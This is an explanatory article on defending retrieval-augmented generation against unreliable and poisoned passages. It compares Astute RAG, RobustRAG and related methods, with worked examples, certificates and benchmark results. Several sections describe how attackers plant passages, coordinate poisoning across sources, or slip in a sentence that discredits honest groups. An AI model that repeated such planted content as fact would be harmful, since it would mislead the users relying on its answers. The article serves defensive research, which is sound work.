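# Comparing answers across groups of retrieved passages and a model's own knowledge as a defence against unreliable retrieval

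## Why retrieved passages can mislead a model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages that a search step fetches for that question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method under that name. It was meant to address two weaknesses of trained models, which sometimes invent facts and whose knowledge is hard to revise, by drawing on documents that people can inspect and replace. AI search products such as Google's AI Overviews, Perplexity and ChatGPT's search now work this way. However, their answers are only as reliable as the documents they use, some of which are wrong.

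### From question to answer

A RAG system has a database of texts, a retriever and a language model. Lewis and colleagues built their database by cutting Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. The retriever converts the question and every passage into vectors (long lists of numbers), so that texts on the same subject end up with similar vectors. In the notation of Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, a text T gets the score

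S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where f_Q and f_T are the programs that encode the question Q and the text, and Sim measures how close the two vectors lie. The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores; k is often five or ten. The model then reads an instruction, the question and the passages, and writes an answer.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "What is the name of the highest mountain?" as its running example. Suppose the retriever returns five passages for this question (k = 5). Two name Mount Everest. A third advertises guided climbs of Kilimanjaro. The fourth comes from a scanned geography book of about 1800, when Europeans thought Chimborazo, in the Andes, was the highest peak on Earth. The fifth comes from a website set up to spread the claim that the answer is Mount Fuji. All five can score well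 because they concern high mountains, and the score measures only closeness of subject, not truth.

A model can also answer from internal knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can use without any retrieved passage. Lewis and colleagues called this parametric memory because it is stored in the model's parameters. Their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer. A present-day model can name the highest mountain without retrieved passages, but it may have learned nothing about a minor novelist or last week's election.

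How the passages reach the model makes a difference too. In one version of the original system, the model worked out the probability of an answer from each passage separately, and the system then added up those probabilities, weighting each by the retriever's confidence in the passage:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z),

with x the question, y the answer and the sum running over the k retrieved passages z. The standard arrangement today is simpler. The system joins all the passages into one text, and the model reads the Fuji page alongside the Everest pages, so that a single passage can change what the model makes of the others. Under either arrangement, a false passage that ranks high carries weight.

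### Irrelevant, mistaken and planted passages

Irrelevant passages, such as the Kilimanjaro advertisement, are on the right subject but do not answer the question, and they are very common. In *ASTUTE RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) ran about 1,000 questions through Google Search, kept ten passages for each, and found that roughly 70% of the passages did not directly contain the correct answer. That figure includes both irrelevant passages and wrong ones. The answers that models gave with and without retrieval often conflicted when a tenth of the passages held the correct answer, but conflicted markedly less often when none did. Wang and colleagues infer that a search that finds nothing useful mostly returns irrelevant text rather than false text.

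Mistaken passages give a wrong answer to the question, though nobody wrote them to mislead. Examples are the old geography book and a page that was correct when written but is now out of date. These passages do more direct damage than irrelevant text because they offer the model a definite alternative. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports that misleading passages overrode correct internal knowledge more often even when only one passage in three was incorrect. Misleading retrieval also raised the models' confidence in their wrong answers, which removes one of the cues a user might have relied on.

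Attackers can also plant poisoned passages to make the model give a false answer of their choosing. They need no access to the model or to the user's question. Editing a wiki, publishing a website or adding a file to a company's document store may be enough, provided the retriever picks up the text and the model bases its answer on it. Zou and colleagues showed that a handful of planted texts in a database of millions could change the answers to most of the questions they targeted. A single planted text can also affect every later user who asks a similar question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 studies. In it, 42 of the 64 attack papers involve tampering with content before retrieval, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers deal mainly with that stage, by guarding the database. Protection therefore depends mostly on defences that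 act after retrieval.

In early 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain staged a public demonstration, which he described in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published an article on his own little-visited website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, ranking himself first and citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. Schneier (2026) discussed the case that February under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data*, but a page that appears in answers within a day has almost certainly come in through retrieval, not training. Gizmodo later found that ChatGPT had dropped the claim and that Google now answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating.

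A journalist at Business Insider tried to take the title with a rival article and failed. Germain guesses that this was because his claim already appeared on his own page, in a few blog posts, and in his BBC article, which repeated it to explain that it was false. If he is right, even a debunking added to the claim's apparent support, which matters for defences that look for agreement.

### Agreement as a test of reliability

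The defence relies on correct answers tending to agree with each other more than honest errors do. A system can therefore group the passages by the answer they support, add what the model recalls unaided, and trust the answer with the best support. In the mountain example, Everest has the support of two passages and the model's memory, Chimborazo and Fuji have one passage each, and the system discards the Kilimanjaro advertisement. In Astute RAG, the method of Wang and colleagues, the model itself does all of this, from recalling what it knows to choosing between the competing answers. The defence depends on the sources being independent. If one person had written three of the five passages to support Fuji, Fuji would tie with Everest, which would have two passages and the model's memory.

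### Measuring a defence

Three measures recur in this research, and an invented example shows how they relate. In it, a system answers ten questions, reading five passages for each. Its clean accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly when no passages have been planted. It gets seven right under that condition, so its clean accuracy is 70%.

An attacker now picks a false answer for each of the ten questions and plants three passages in support of it. Not every planted passage reaches the model, because each has to compete with honest passages for the five places. The poison count is the number of poisoned passages among those actually retrieved for a question. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, call the same quantity "retrieved poison occupancy". Here it varies from zero to three:

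| Poison count | Questions | Attacker's answer | Correct answer | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Here it is four out of ten, or 40%. Accuracy under attack is 50%. The two do not add up to 100% because the system answered one question wrongly without giving the attacker's answer. The success rate also varied with the number of poisoned passages. With one, the attack never worked, and with three, it worked on three questions out of five, so a result that omits this number is hard to interpret.

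Papers calculate the attack success rate over different sets of questions. Zou and colleagues count every targeted question, as above. Li and colleagues mostly count only questions for which at least one poisoned passage was retrieved, which here gives four out of nine, or 44%. They also score answers by looking for the expected words, so an answer that mentions both Everest and Fuji counts as both correct and a successful attack.

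A low attack success rate means little by itself. As Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *TrustRAG*, a system that refused every question would score zero but be useless. They define the goal of a defence as reducing the attack success rate while keeping accuracy above a set minimum.

Six question sets supply nearly all the results in this area:

- Natural Questions consists of real, anonymised queries that people typed into Google, with answers that annotators marked on Wikipedia pages.
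- TriviaQA contains 95,000 question-and-answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts, which Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, matched with separately gathered evidence.
- BioASQ is a yearly challenge in which, as *BioASQ Synergy* describes, biomedical experts write research questions for systems to answer from the medical literature in MEDLINE.
- PopQA comes from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) and has 14,000 questions about little-discussed facts, the kind that models often fail to recall.
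- HotpotQA, by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), has 113,000 questions that require a system to combine several Wikipedia documents.
- MS MARCO, which *MS MARCO* (2016) introduced, draws about a million questions from Bing's search logs and pairs them with human-written answers.

Wang and colleagues tested Astute RAG mainly on the first four sets. The studies of poisoning by Zou, Zhou and Li and their colleagues all use Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. Natural Questions is therefore the only set with evidence about both ordinary noise and attacks, and even its results differ widely between papers. Undefended RAG has a clean accuracy on Natural Questions of 44.4% in Wang and colleagues' test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 71% in Zhou and colleagues' test with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and 32.8% in Li and colleagues' test with Qwen2.5-7B. Differences this large between set-ups can hide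 the effect of a defence, so methods can be compared safely only within a single paper.

### From RobustRAG to coordinated poisoning

Zou and colleagues published their attack in February 2024, and Xiang and colleagues presented the first of the defences, RobustRAG, in May. It has the model answer from separate groups of passages and then combines the answers. For some questions it provides a certificate, a proof that the answer stays correct whatever an attacker writes in a stated number of passages. The evaluation mostly covers small numbers of bad passages, typically one in ten.

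RobustRAG makes no explicit use of the model's internal knowledge. Wang and colleagues argued that such methods might suffer badly when most of the passages are poor, and in October 2024 they proposed Astute RAG as a remedy. They designed it for the unreliable results of ordinary web search, where attackers are one of several hazards. Zhou and colleagues followed in January 2025 with TrustRAG, which focuses on attackers. It compares passages with the model's internal knowledge much as Astute RAG does, but first applies a filter that looks for passages whose vectors cluster suspiciously tightly.

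*ReliabilityRAG* (September 2025) keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another, and breaks ties by choosing the set with the higher-ranked documents. Shen, Imana and colleagues reason that search engines have spent two decades making the top places hard to capture.

In 2026, research turned to coordinated poisoning, in which an attacker plants several differently worded passages that support the same false answer. *MIRAGE* (2026), a July paper on defending longer answers, lists as a limitation that misinformation repeated across sources may look trustworthy. In August, *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) described planted documents that each passed an individual check when added to the database, then together filled the entire retrieved set.

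Two defences from October 2026 treat close agreement as a possible warning sign. CoordGuard, by Li and colleagues, looks for groups of passages that are unusually close to both one another and the question, and can remove them before the model reads anything. *GuardRAG* (2026) also removes suspicious clusters. Both can discard legitimate passages that are similar because they describe the same fact, and *GuardRAG* leaves to future work the problem of distinguishing genuine agreement from coordination.

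## Recalling, grouping, answering and selecting, step by step

Astute RAG consists of three prompts and a few lines of code that pass text between them. It needs no training and no changes to the retriever, so a developer can run it on a commercial model through an API. With the default settings, each question takes two calls to the model. In the first, the model writes down what it remembers about the question. In the second, it reads that text together with the retrieved passages, sorts everything into groups, proposes an answer for each group and selects one. Wang and colleagues presented the final version in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

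### The algorithm

The procedure takes these inputs:

- q is the question.
- E = [e_1, …, e_n] is the list of n retrieved passages. Wang and colleagues used ten.
- M is the language model, and M(…) stands for the text it returns when given the items in the brackets.
- m̂ is the largest number of passages that the model may write from memory.
- t is the number of rounds of consolidation, the step in which the model merges agreeing passages, separates conflicting ones and drops irrelevant ones.
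- p_gen, p_con and p_ans are the prompts for recalling, consolidating and answering.

The steps are:

```
1.  I ← M(p_gen, q, m̂)
2.  D_0 ← E ⊕ I
3.  S_0 ← [1 if d is in E, otherwise 0, for each d in D_0]
4.  if t = 1:
        a ← M(p_ans, q, ⟨D_0, S_0⟩)
5.  if t > 1:
        for j = 0, …, t − 2:
            ⟨D_(j+1), S_(j+1)⟩ ← M(p_con, q, ⟨D_0, S_0⟩, ⟨D_j, S_j⟩)
        a ← M(p_ans, q, ⟨D_0, S_0⟩, ⟨D_(t−1), S_(t−1)⟩)
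6.  return a
```

Line 1 produces I, the list of recalled passages. The sign ⊕ joins two lists, so D_0 is the pool of all retrieved and recalled passages. S_0 labels each passage with its source, 1 for retrieved and 0 for recalled. D_j is the shorter set of merged passages after j rounds of consolidation, S_j records where each merged passage came from, and a is the final answer.

The loop above differs from the listing that Wang and colleagues printed only in starting at j = 0 instead of j = 1. Their version therefore needs a D_1 that no earlier line has produced. Starting at zero fixes this and gives t + 1 calls, the number they report.

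For the question about the highest mountain, E holds five passages. If the model recalls one passage naming Everest, D_0 has six entries and S_0 is [1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0]. A good consolidation would leave three groups, one each for Everest, Chimborazo and Fuji.

### Recalling before reading

The first step adapts GenRead, a method from *Generate rather than Retrieve* (2022). There, InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, wrote a passage about a question and then used it to answer. It scored 6.9 points higher on three question sets than when it answered directly, with the same parameters and no new data. Writing at length apparently lets a model use knowledge that it does not use when it answers in a few words.

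GenRead was designed to generate varied passages, whereas Wang and colleagues wanted reliable ones. In their recall prompt, they ask the model for a document that gives accurate and relevant information to answer the question, and tell it to write "I don't know" where the information is unclear or uncertain. They took the idea of putting such principles in the prompt from Constitutional AI, a method of steering a model with written rules.

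The paper describes the model as free to choose how many passages to write, up to m̂, with different information in each. However, the printed prompt asks for a single document and has no slot for m̂, so it fits the default limit of one, and a developer who wants more must add an instruction. With the limit at one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an average of 0.69 passages per question, so it wrote nothing for about three questions in ten. With the limit at two, the average was 1.24.

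During this step the model is given only the question, so a poisoned passage cannot change what the model recalls, though it can still change how much weight the model gives the recalled text later. The recalled text is most useful when nearly all the retrieved passages are irrelevant or wrong, because it may be the only text in the pool that supports the correct answer. It can also be false, in which case the pool contains a false passage that is fluent and directly on topic.

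Two later methods also compare retrieved text with the model's own knowledge, but they train the model to do so. Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Prior-Guided Reasoning for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation under Conflicts*, confirm that conflicting documents do less harm when a model first recalls what it knows. They then train models to reason from that knowledge without writing it out, so the models generate less text. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) classes Astute RAG among methods that rely on prompts to compare sources, and instead trains the model to choose between memory and retrieved text as it answers. Both methods need access to the model's parameters, which customers of most commercial models do not have.

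Astute RAG is also harder to test because it uses the model's memory. *Architecture Matters* (2026) points out that this memory may already contain the information in the documents used for a test, including those behind Natural Questions. When a model answers correctly despite a false passage, it may therefore have recalled the answer without any help from the grouping.

### Merging, separating and dropping

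Wang and colleagues' consolidation prompt, p_con, contains the question, the labelled pool and three rules. The model must cluster documents that give consistent information and summarise each cluster in one concise document. It must keep conflicting documents apart, so that each new document preserves one version of the facts. It must leave out anything irrelevant to the question. For every new document, the model must also state whether the information came from memory or from retrieval, and list the numbers of the original documents.

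A merged passage can draw on both memory and retrieval, so the labels after the first round are no longer simple ones and zeros. The document numbers matter more in practice because a developer can use them to trace a group back to its passages and check whether those passages support the summary.

In Astute RAG, the model groups passages by reading them and judging what they mean, without a similarity score or threshold. The prompt does not define "consistent". The model can therefore group two passages that share hardly any words, and separate two that differ only in a name or a date. A program that compares vectors may well get both cases wrong, since vectors mostly capture the subject of a text. However, the grouping is only as good as the model's reading, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on advanced models that follow instructions well.

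If a developer asks for further rounds, the model receives the original pool again along with the latest merged passages. It can then restore a detail an earlier summary left out, or split a group it should not have merged.

### Proposing answers and selecting one

The answering prompt, p_ans, begins by repeating the consolidation rules word for word. The model proposes a possible answer for each group, with a confidence score "based on the credibility and agreement of the information". It then selects "the most accurate and well-supported answer" and puts it between two markers so that a program can extract it.

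This repetition lets the default settings work with two calls. When t is 1, the developer skips p_con and gives the labelled pool straight to p_ans, and the model groups the passages, proposes answers and selects one in a single response. When t is 2, the model consolidates once in a separate round and again as it answers, so t includes the round inside the final call. Wang and colleagues gave the model no worked examples and ran it at temperature zero, which makes it choose the most probable next word each time.

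They list four things that the comparison lets the model consider:

- the source of the information, whether memory or retrieval;
- confirmation across sources, such as a website that agrees with the model's memory;
- frequency, or how many passages support the answer;
- thoroughness, or how fully the passages cover the matter.

No formula combines these factors. The answering prompt contains no weights and does not refer to frequency or thoroughness by name. The model writes the confidence scores as text. They need not add up to 100%, and no code compares them, so the model could in principle select an answer that it scored lower than another.

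This flexibility helps when one careful source contradicts several careless ones, a case that a simple count would get wrong. But a developer cannot set how many websites should outweigh the model's memory, or work out how many false passages would change an answer. Astute RAG therefore cannot provide the kind of certificate that RobustRAG can give for some questions.

### When retrieval corrects memory

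Wang and colleagues show the model's intermediate text for two questions. The first is "Who plays David in Alvin and the Chipmunks?" The correct answer is Jason Lee, who plays Dave Seville in the live-action films. Without retrieval, the model answered Zachary Levi.

In the first step, the model wrote a passage stating that Levi plays Dave Seville in all the films, both live-action and animated. The instruction to admit uncertainty did not prevent this, since the model gave no sign of being unsure. The false passage joined the ten retrieved ones, apparently as document 1, and the model sorted all eleven:

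| Group | Documents | Source | Content | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 6, 9, 11 | Retrieval | Jason Lee plays David Seville in the live-action films | 95% |
| B | 1, 7 | Memory and retrieval | Zachary Levi plays Toby Seville, "who becomes David Seville" | 25% |
| C | 3, 4, 5, 8, 10 | Retrieval | Irrelevant | None |

The model's explanation for group A's high score was that several sources confirmed the answer. It gave group B a lower score because its own knowledge conflicted with the external sources, and because the group introduced another character, which caused confusion. The model selected Jason Lee as the answer.

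Ordinary RAG also answered this question correctly. The example shows that adding a false recollection did no harm, even though one retrieved passage seemed to support it. Wang and colleagues describe this as avoiding confirmation bias, here a model's tendency to prefer text that matches its own recollections.

Group B also shows a risk in merging passages. In the films, Toby and Dave are cousins. The claim that one becomes the other seems to come from the model combining its memory with document 7, which presumably described Levi's real role. If so, consolidation produced a new false statement by treating two incompatible passages as consistent. The error didn't affect the final answer because group B's answer wasn't selected.

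### When memory finds the right passage

The second question is "Who won the Oscar for best actor when Titanic was nominated?" Without retrieval, the model correctly answered Jack Nicholson. Ordinary RAG gave no answer, because hardly any of the retrieved text was about that award.

This time the model recalled that Nicholson won at the 70th Academy Awards in 1998 for *As Good as It Gets*. It then produced five groups:

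| Group | Documents | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 6 | Memory and retrieval | Jack Nicholson won the best actor Oscar |
| 2 | 2, 7 | Retrieval | Walt Disney holds the record for most Oscars |
| 3 | 3, 5, 6 | Retrieval | *Titanic* received 14 nominations |
| 4 | 4 | Retrieval | Leonardo DiCaprio was not nominated |
| 5 | 8, 9, 10, 11 | Retrieval | Irrelevant |

The model gave Nicholson a confidence of 100%, citing the agreement between its memory and a reliable external source, and dismissed the other groups as irrelevant to the question. Document 6 already contained the answer, and the recalled passage helped the model pick it out.

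Document 6 appears in two groups because it mentions both Nicholson's award and the nominations for *Titanic*. A passage can therefore belong to more than one consistency group, and code that processes the model's output should allow for this. The code should also handle groups without answers, since in both examples the model put irrelevant passages in a group of their own instead of leaving them out as instructed.

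The scores do not seem to follow a simple count of sources. Jason Lee scored 95% with four retrieved passages, while Nicholson scored 100% with one retrieved passage and a recollection. Nicholson may have scored higher because there was no rival answer. The model may also give more weight to agreement with its own memory than to another website. That would be reasonable if the two were independent, but they often are not, since a website and a model can both have picked up the same common error.

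### Reading all the groups in one context

In both examples, the model's context contained the whole pool when it assigned the scores. The model needs the passages together to detect conflicts between them. But a passage in a shared context can also influence how the model judges the other passages, in addition to supporting the answer it contains.

Suppose that the planted page about Mount Fuji included the sentence "Many websites still repeat the old figure for Everest, which surveyors have since withdrawn." This would give the model a reason to distrust the Everest group while judging its credibility, without adding a passage to the Fuji group. The source labels offer little protection because they distinguish only memory from retrieval, so the honest and planted pages carry the same label. Grouping separates the candidate answers, but a passage in one group can still affect how the model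 judges another.

The alternative is isolation, which means giving the model each passage separately so that one cannot affect the answer drawn from another. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, use it in the first round of a system called MADAM-RAG. Each document goes to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone. Another call to the model, the aggregator, then compares the answers and writes a summary. In later rounds, each copy may revise its answer after reading the summary. Isolation gives every document a full reading and keeps an answer found in only one document from being lost among more common ones. It weakens after the first round because the summary carries information between copies. RobustRAG avoids this by combining the separate answers without a debate.

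Wang, Prasad and colleagues also looked at questions with more than one right answer. Asked for Michael Jordan's year of birth, a system may retrieve pages about the basketball player, born in 1963, and about the computer scientist, born in 1956. Astute RAG would normally put these pages in separate groups and discard one group, so for their tests the researchers changed the final instruction to have the model select every well-supported answer.

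Even so, Astute RAG did worse on AmbigDocs, a set of such questions, than a prompt that contained all the documents. It scored 46.8% against 54.2% with Llama 3.3 70B, 39.8% against 41.2% with Qwen2.5 72B, and 15.0% against 51.5% with GPT-4o-mini. A response counted as correct only if it included every right answer and no wrong one. The comparison was not quite even, because the simple prompt included a worked example of how to report two birth years for Michael Jordan, and the Astute RAG prompts had no example. That may account for part of the gap, but changing the last instruction may still not be enough to handle ambiguous questions.

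### Which design choices make a difference

Wang and colleagues tested several of their choices by removing or replacing one part at a time. They ran some of these tests on Gemini 1.5 Pro and others on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. The full set has 1,042 questions, so a difference of one percentage point is about ten questions, and several of the effects are smaller than that.

On Gemini, these were the overall results:

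| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 53.7% |
| RAG with irrelevant retrieved passages removed | 54.8% |
| GenRead (recalled passages added, nothing removed) | 54.7% |
| Recalled passages added, irrelevant ones removed | 57.9% |
| Astute RAG without source labels | 58.6% |
| Astute RAG | 59.2% |

**Filtering without consolidation.** Removing irrelevant retrieved passages alone improved results by about one point, as did adding recalled passages alone. Doing both improved them by 4.2 points. The two seem to work better together, perhaps because the recalled passage shows the model what a relevant passage would contain, as it did in the Oscar example. The full method added another 1.3 points.

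The filtering tests support a more modest claim than Wang and colleagues' conclusion that consolidation is critical to the gains. About three quarters of the improvement over ordinary RAG was already there before the model grouped anything. On PopQA, the set of questions about little-discussed facts, filtering the combined pool scored about the same as the full method (40.4% against 40.5%). These questions came with ordinary search results, however. Grouping may matter more where several passages give definite but conflicting answers, and the average over all the questions would not show that.

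Simply adding recalled passages can make results worse. On Claude, GenRead scored 53.6%, compared with 55.5% for ordinary RAG, so a developer who adopts the recall step should also include the steps that follow it.

Asking the model to reconsider its first answer in light of the retrieved passages gave 57.5% on Gemini, and letting it choose between answering with and without retrieval gave 57.6%. Astute RAG's lead over both is under two points, but it suggests some benefit from setting out the competing answers explicitly. CompAct, which condenses retrieved text before the model answers, scored 46.0% on Gemini and 48.4% on Claude, well below ordinary RAG on both. Wang and colleagues found that compression often removed helpful information and struggled to identify false statements when passages conflicted. Consolidation also shortens the text, but it instructs the model to keep each side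 of a disagreement.

**Source labels.** Telling the model which passages came from memory raised Gemini's accuracy from 58.6% to 59.2%, a difference of about six questions. The gain came mostly from Natural Questions, where accuracy rose from 48.1% to 50.2%. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 82.3% to 81.6%. Chance could explain changes this small. But the labels add almost no overhead, and they let readers see when an answer rests on the model's memory alone.

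On Claude, increasing m̂, the limit on recalled passages, from one to two raised overall accuracy from 61.7% to 62.0%, a gain of three questions. Accuracy rose slightly on TriviaQA and BioASQ and fell slightly on PopQA. Wang and colleagues kept the limit at one for efficiency and to restrict the influence of the model's own knowledge. A second passage may help when the model recalls two plausible answers. But both passages come from the same source, and a model that counts supporting passages could count two versions of one memory as independent confirmation.

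**More rounds.** The two models responded differently to extra consolidation:

| Rounds (t) | Calls | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 61.7% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 3 | 62.7% | 59.7% |
| 3 | 4 | 62.9% | 59.2% |

Claude gained a point from the second round and very little from the third. Gemini's average ended where it began, but its accuracy changed on individual datasets. Between one round and three, it rose from 58.0% to 60.1% on BioASQ and from 40.5% to 42.1% on PopQA, and fell from 50.2% to 48.5% on Natural Questions and from 81.6% to 80.2% on TriviaQA. Wang and colleagues explain that the first two datasets depend more on retrieved information, and that each round removes some noise from it. They say the other two didn't improve further because retrieved information matters less there. Each rewriting may also give the model another chance to drop or distort correct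 information. Wang and colleagues suggest extra rounds for long contexts, and the default seems a sensible starting point for ten short passages.

Language models can give more weight to text in some positions of a prompt than in others. Alessio, Faggioli and colleagues reported that the way sentences were arranged in conversational search could improve results by up to 55% over a random order. Wang and colleagues tried five passage orders on Claude: random, ascending, descending and two that alternate between the ends of the list. Ordinary RAG scored between 54.5% and 55.7% across these orders, and Astute RAG between 61.4% and 62.0%.

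They infer that consolidation makes the method less sensitive to order. The overall figures support this, but on PopQA Astute RAG varied more with order (41.6% to 44.4%) than ordinary RAG did (34.8% to 36.0%). The overall effect of order is small, which agrees with later work on realistic searches. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) found that moving the one relevant passage could change accuracy by up to five points in a controlled test. With real search results, which may include several relevant passages or none, along with misleading ones, no arrangement did significantly better than shuffling.

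## Answering from separate passages and counting the results

Astute RAG has the model weigh every passage in a single call. RobustRAG, by Xiang and colleagues, and ReliabilityRAG, by Shen and colleagues, instead have the model answer from each passage, or each small group of passages, separately. A rule fixed in advance then determines how the answers count. A planted page can corrupt only the answer from its own group, so a researcher can work out how many bad passages the final answer would withstand.

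### Dividing the passages into groups

RobustRAG takes the k retrieved passages in the retriever's order and puts every ω neighbouring passages into one group. The number of groups is

m = ⌈k/ω⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Ten passages in groups of three therefore make four groups, the last with a single passage. These are not consistency groups. Passages share a group because they are neighbours in the ranking, whether or not they agree.

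Larger groups give better answers because the model has more text to work with for each one. They are also easier to corrupt, since one planted passage can spoil its whole group's answer and fewer other groups remain to outvote it. With ten groups of one passage each, two planted passages leave eight unaffected answers against two corrupted ones. If there are only four groups and the two planted passages land in different ones, the split is two against two. At ω = 10, all the passages are in one group and the method is ordinary RAG.

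Xiang and colleagues measured this trade-off with the model Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news. With one passage per group, one version of RobustRAG scored seven points below ordinary RAG when no passages had been planted. With groups of three, the gap closed, and the researchers could still certify some answers, though fewer. The examples below use their default of one passage per group.

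### How large a lead is safe

The simplest rule is a majority vote, which works when the possible answers are known in advance, as in a multiple-choice test. Suppose a search for the highest mountain returns ten honest passages, and the model draws these answers from them:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Everest | Everest | K2 | Everest | None | Everest | K2 | Everest | Everest | None |

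"None" means that the passage did not answer the question, so it casts no vote. Everest wins by six votes to two.

An attacker now plants k′ passages. The retriever still returns ten, so the planted passages push k′ honest ones off the bottom of the list, wherever they themselves land. The top k − k′ honest passages stay, and their answers stay the same because the model reads each one separately. Let W be the votes for the leading answer among these remaining passages, and R the votes for the runner-up. The attacker can add at most k′ votes to a rival and cannot take any from the leader. The leader is therefore certain to win if

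W > R + k′, or in other words W − R > k′.

This condition is the certificate. A lead of exactly k′ is not enough because the attacker could force a tie.

| Planted passages (k′) | Honest passages left | Everest | K2 | Lead | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | No |

With two planted passages, the attacker can raise K2 to four votes, but Everest still wins with five. With three, K2 beats Everest by five votes to four. Three planted passages for Fuji would not be enough, because Fuji would have only three votes to Everest's four. The attacker needs fewer planted passages to promote a wrong answer that some genuine pages already give, and the certificate covers that worst case.

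The certificate holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, but it proves only that the answer is stable. If most honest pages repeated the same error, the answer would be just as stable but wrong. Xiang and colleagues therefore report certified accuracy, the share of questions for which every answer an attacker could cause is still correct.

To calculate this, they start from honest passages and a known correct answer. A live system has neither, because it cannot identify which of its ten passages are planted. A developer can use a stricter check. If k′ of the passages are planted, the honest ones they displaced might have given the leader k′ fewer votes and a rival k′ more. So a lead of more than 2k′ votes among all ten passages shows that a clean search would have had the same winner. Everest's lead of four passes this check for one planted passage but not for two.

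The same threshold applies to an attacker who can edit pages the search already returns, since an edit can turn a vote for the leading answer into a vote for a rival answer.

### Combining answers written in free text

Most questions do not come with a list of options, and a simple program would count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. RobustRAG handles this problem in two ways.

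**Keyword aggregation** counts words instead of whole answers:

1. The model answers from each passage, or writes "I don't know". The number of actual answers is n.
2. A program picks out the informative words in each answer, such as nouns, names, numbers and adjectives, along with phrases made of neighbouring informative words. Each word or phrase counts once per answer, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it within a passage.
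3. The program keeps the words that appear in at least μ answers, where μ = min(α·n, β).
4. The model receives the question and the surviving words in alphabetical order, without any passages, and writes the final answer.

α sets the threshold as a share of the answers, and β caps the number required. The defaults for short answers are α = 0.2 and β = 3. In the mountain example n is 8, so μ is 1.6 and any word found in at least two answers is kept. The final prompt includes both Everest and K2 but not their counts, so the model chooses between the two names itself and may draw on its internal knowledge.

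If the attacker plants one passage for Fuji, μ rises to 1.8 and the program discards Fuji, which has only one mention. With two planted passages, the program keeps Fuji, because ten answers can raise μ no higher than 2. A developer who expects two planted passages therefore needs a higher α. At 0.3, μ in this example would be 2.7, and only Everest would remain. However, a higher threshold also removes useful words that appear in only a few legitimate passages.

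To certify an answer, Xiang and colleagues find the words just below the cut-off, since an attacker could decide whether they are kept. They try every combination of these words, have the model write a final answer for each, and record the worst answer. Fifteen such words give 32,768 combinations. If there are more than 15, they stop and count the question as uncertified.

**Decoding aggregation** combines the passages while the model is writing. It first drops any passage from which the model would almost certainly reply "I don't know" (a probability of at least γ, set at 0.99). It then builds the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word:

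1. For each remaining passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, continuing from the answer so far.
2. The program adds up the probabilities across passages and finds the two tokens with the highest totals, p₁ and p₂.
3. If p₁ − p₂ is greater than a threshold η, the program adds the leading token to the answer.
4. Otherwise it adds the token that the model would choose with no passages at all.

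No probability exceeds 1, so a planted passage can add at most 1 to any total. For short answers η is 0, and the certificate applies the same voting rule at every token, requiring the lead among the genuine passages to exceed k′. If "Everest" totals 5.2 and "K2" totals 1.9 among those passages, the lead of 3.3 is safe against three planted passages.

For long answers, η is 1 or 4, so close decisions fall back on the model's memory, which the attacker cannot change. If an attacker could change the choice between the leading token and the one from memory, the proof follows both branches and scores all the complete answers that result. When η is at least k′, the attacker can never insert a token of their own, but the answer may still be poor because the model may remember nothing useful about the question.

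The keyword method works with any model, but the decoding method needs the probabilities for every token. This made it impractical for GPT-3.5, where each token would have required separate API calls.

### What RobustRAG can certify

The first results come from models with about seven billion parameters, released in 2023 and far weaker than current ones. Xiang and colleagues used 100 questions from each set and ten Google results per question, and certified answers against one planted passage:

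| Questions | Method | Mistral 7B, clean | Mistral 7B, certified | Llama 2 7B, clean | Llama 2 7B, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Majority vote | 81% | 71% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, free text | Keywords | 71% | 38% | 64% | 34% |
| RealtimeQA, free text | Decoding | 62% | 37% | 61% | 31% |
| Natural Questions | Keywords | 61% | 26% | 56% | 31% |
| Natural Questions | Decoding | 62% | 29% | 53% | 36% |

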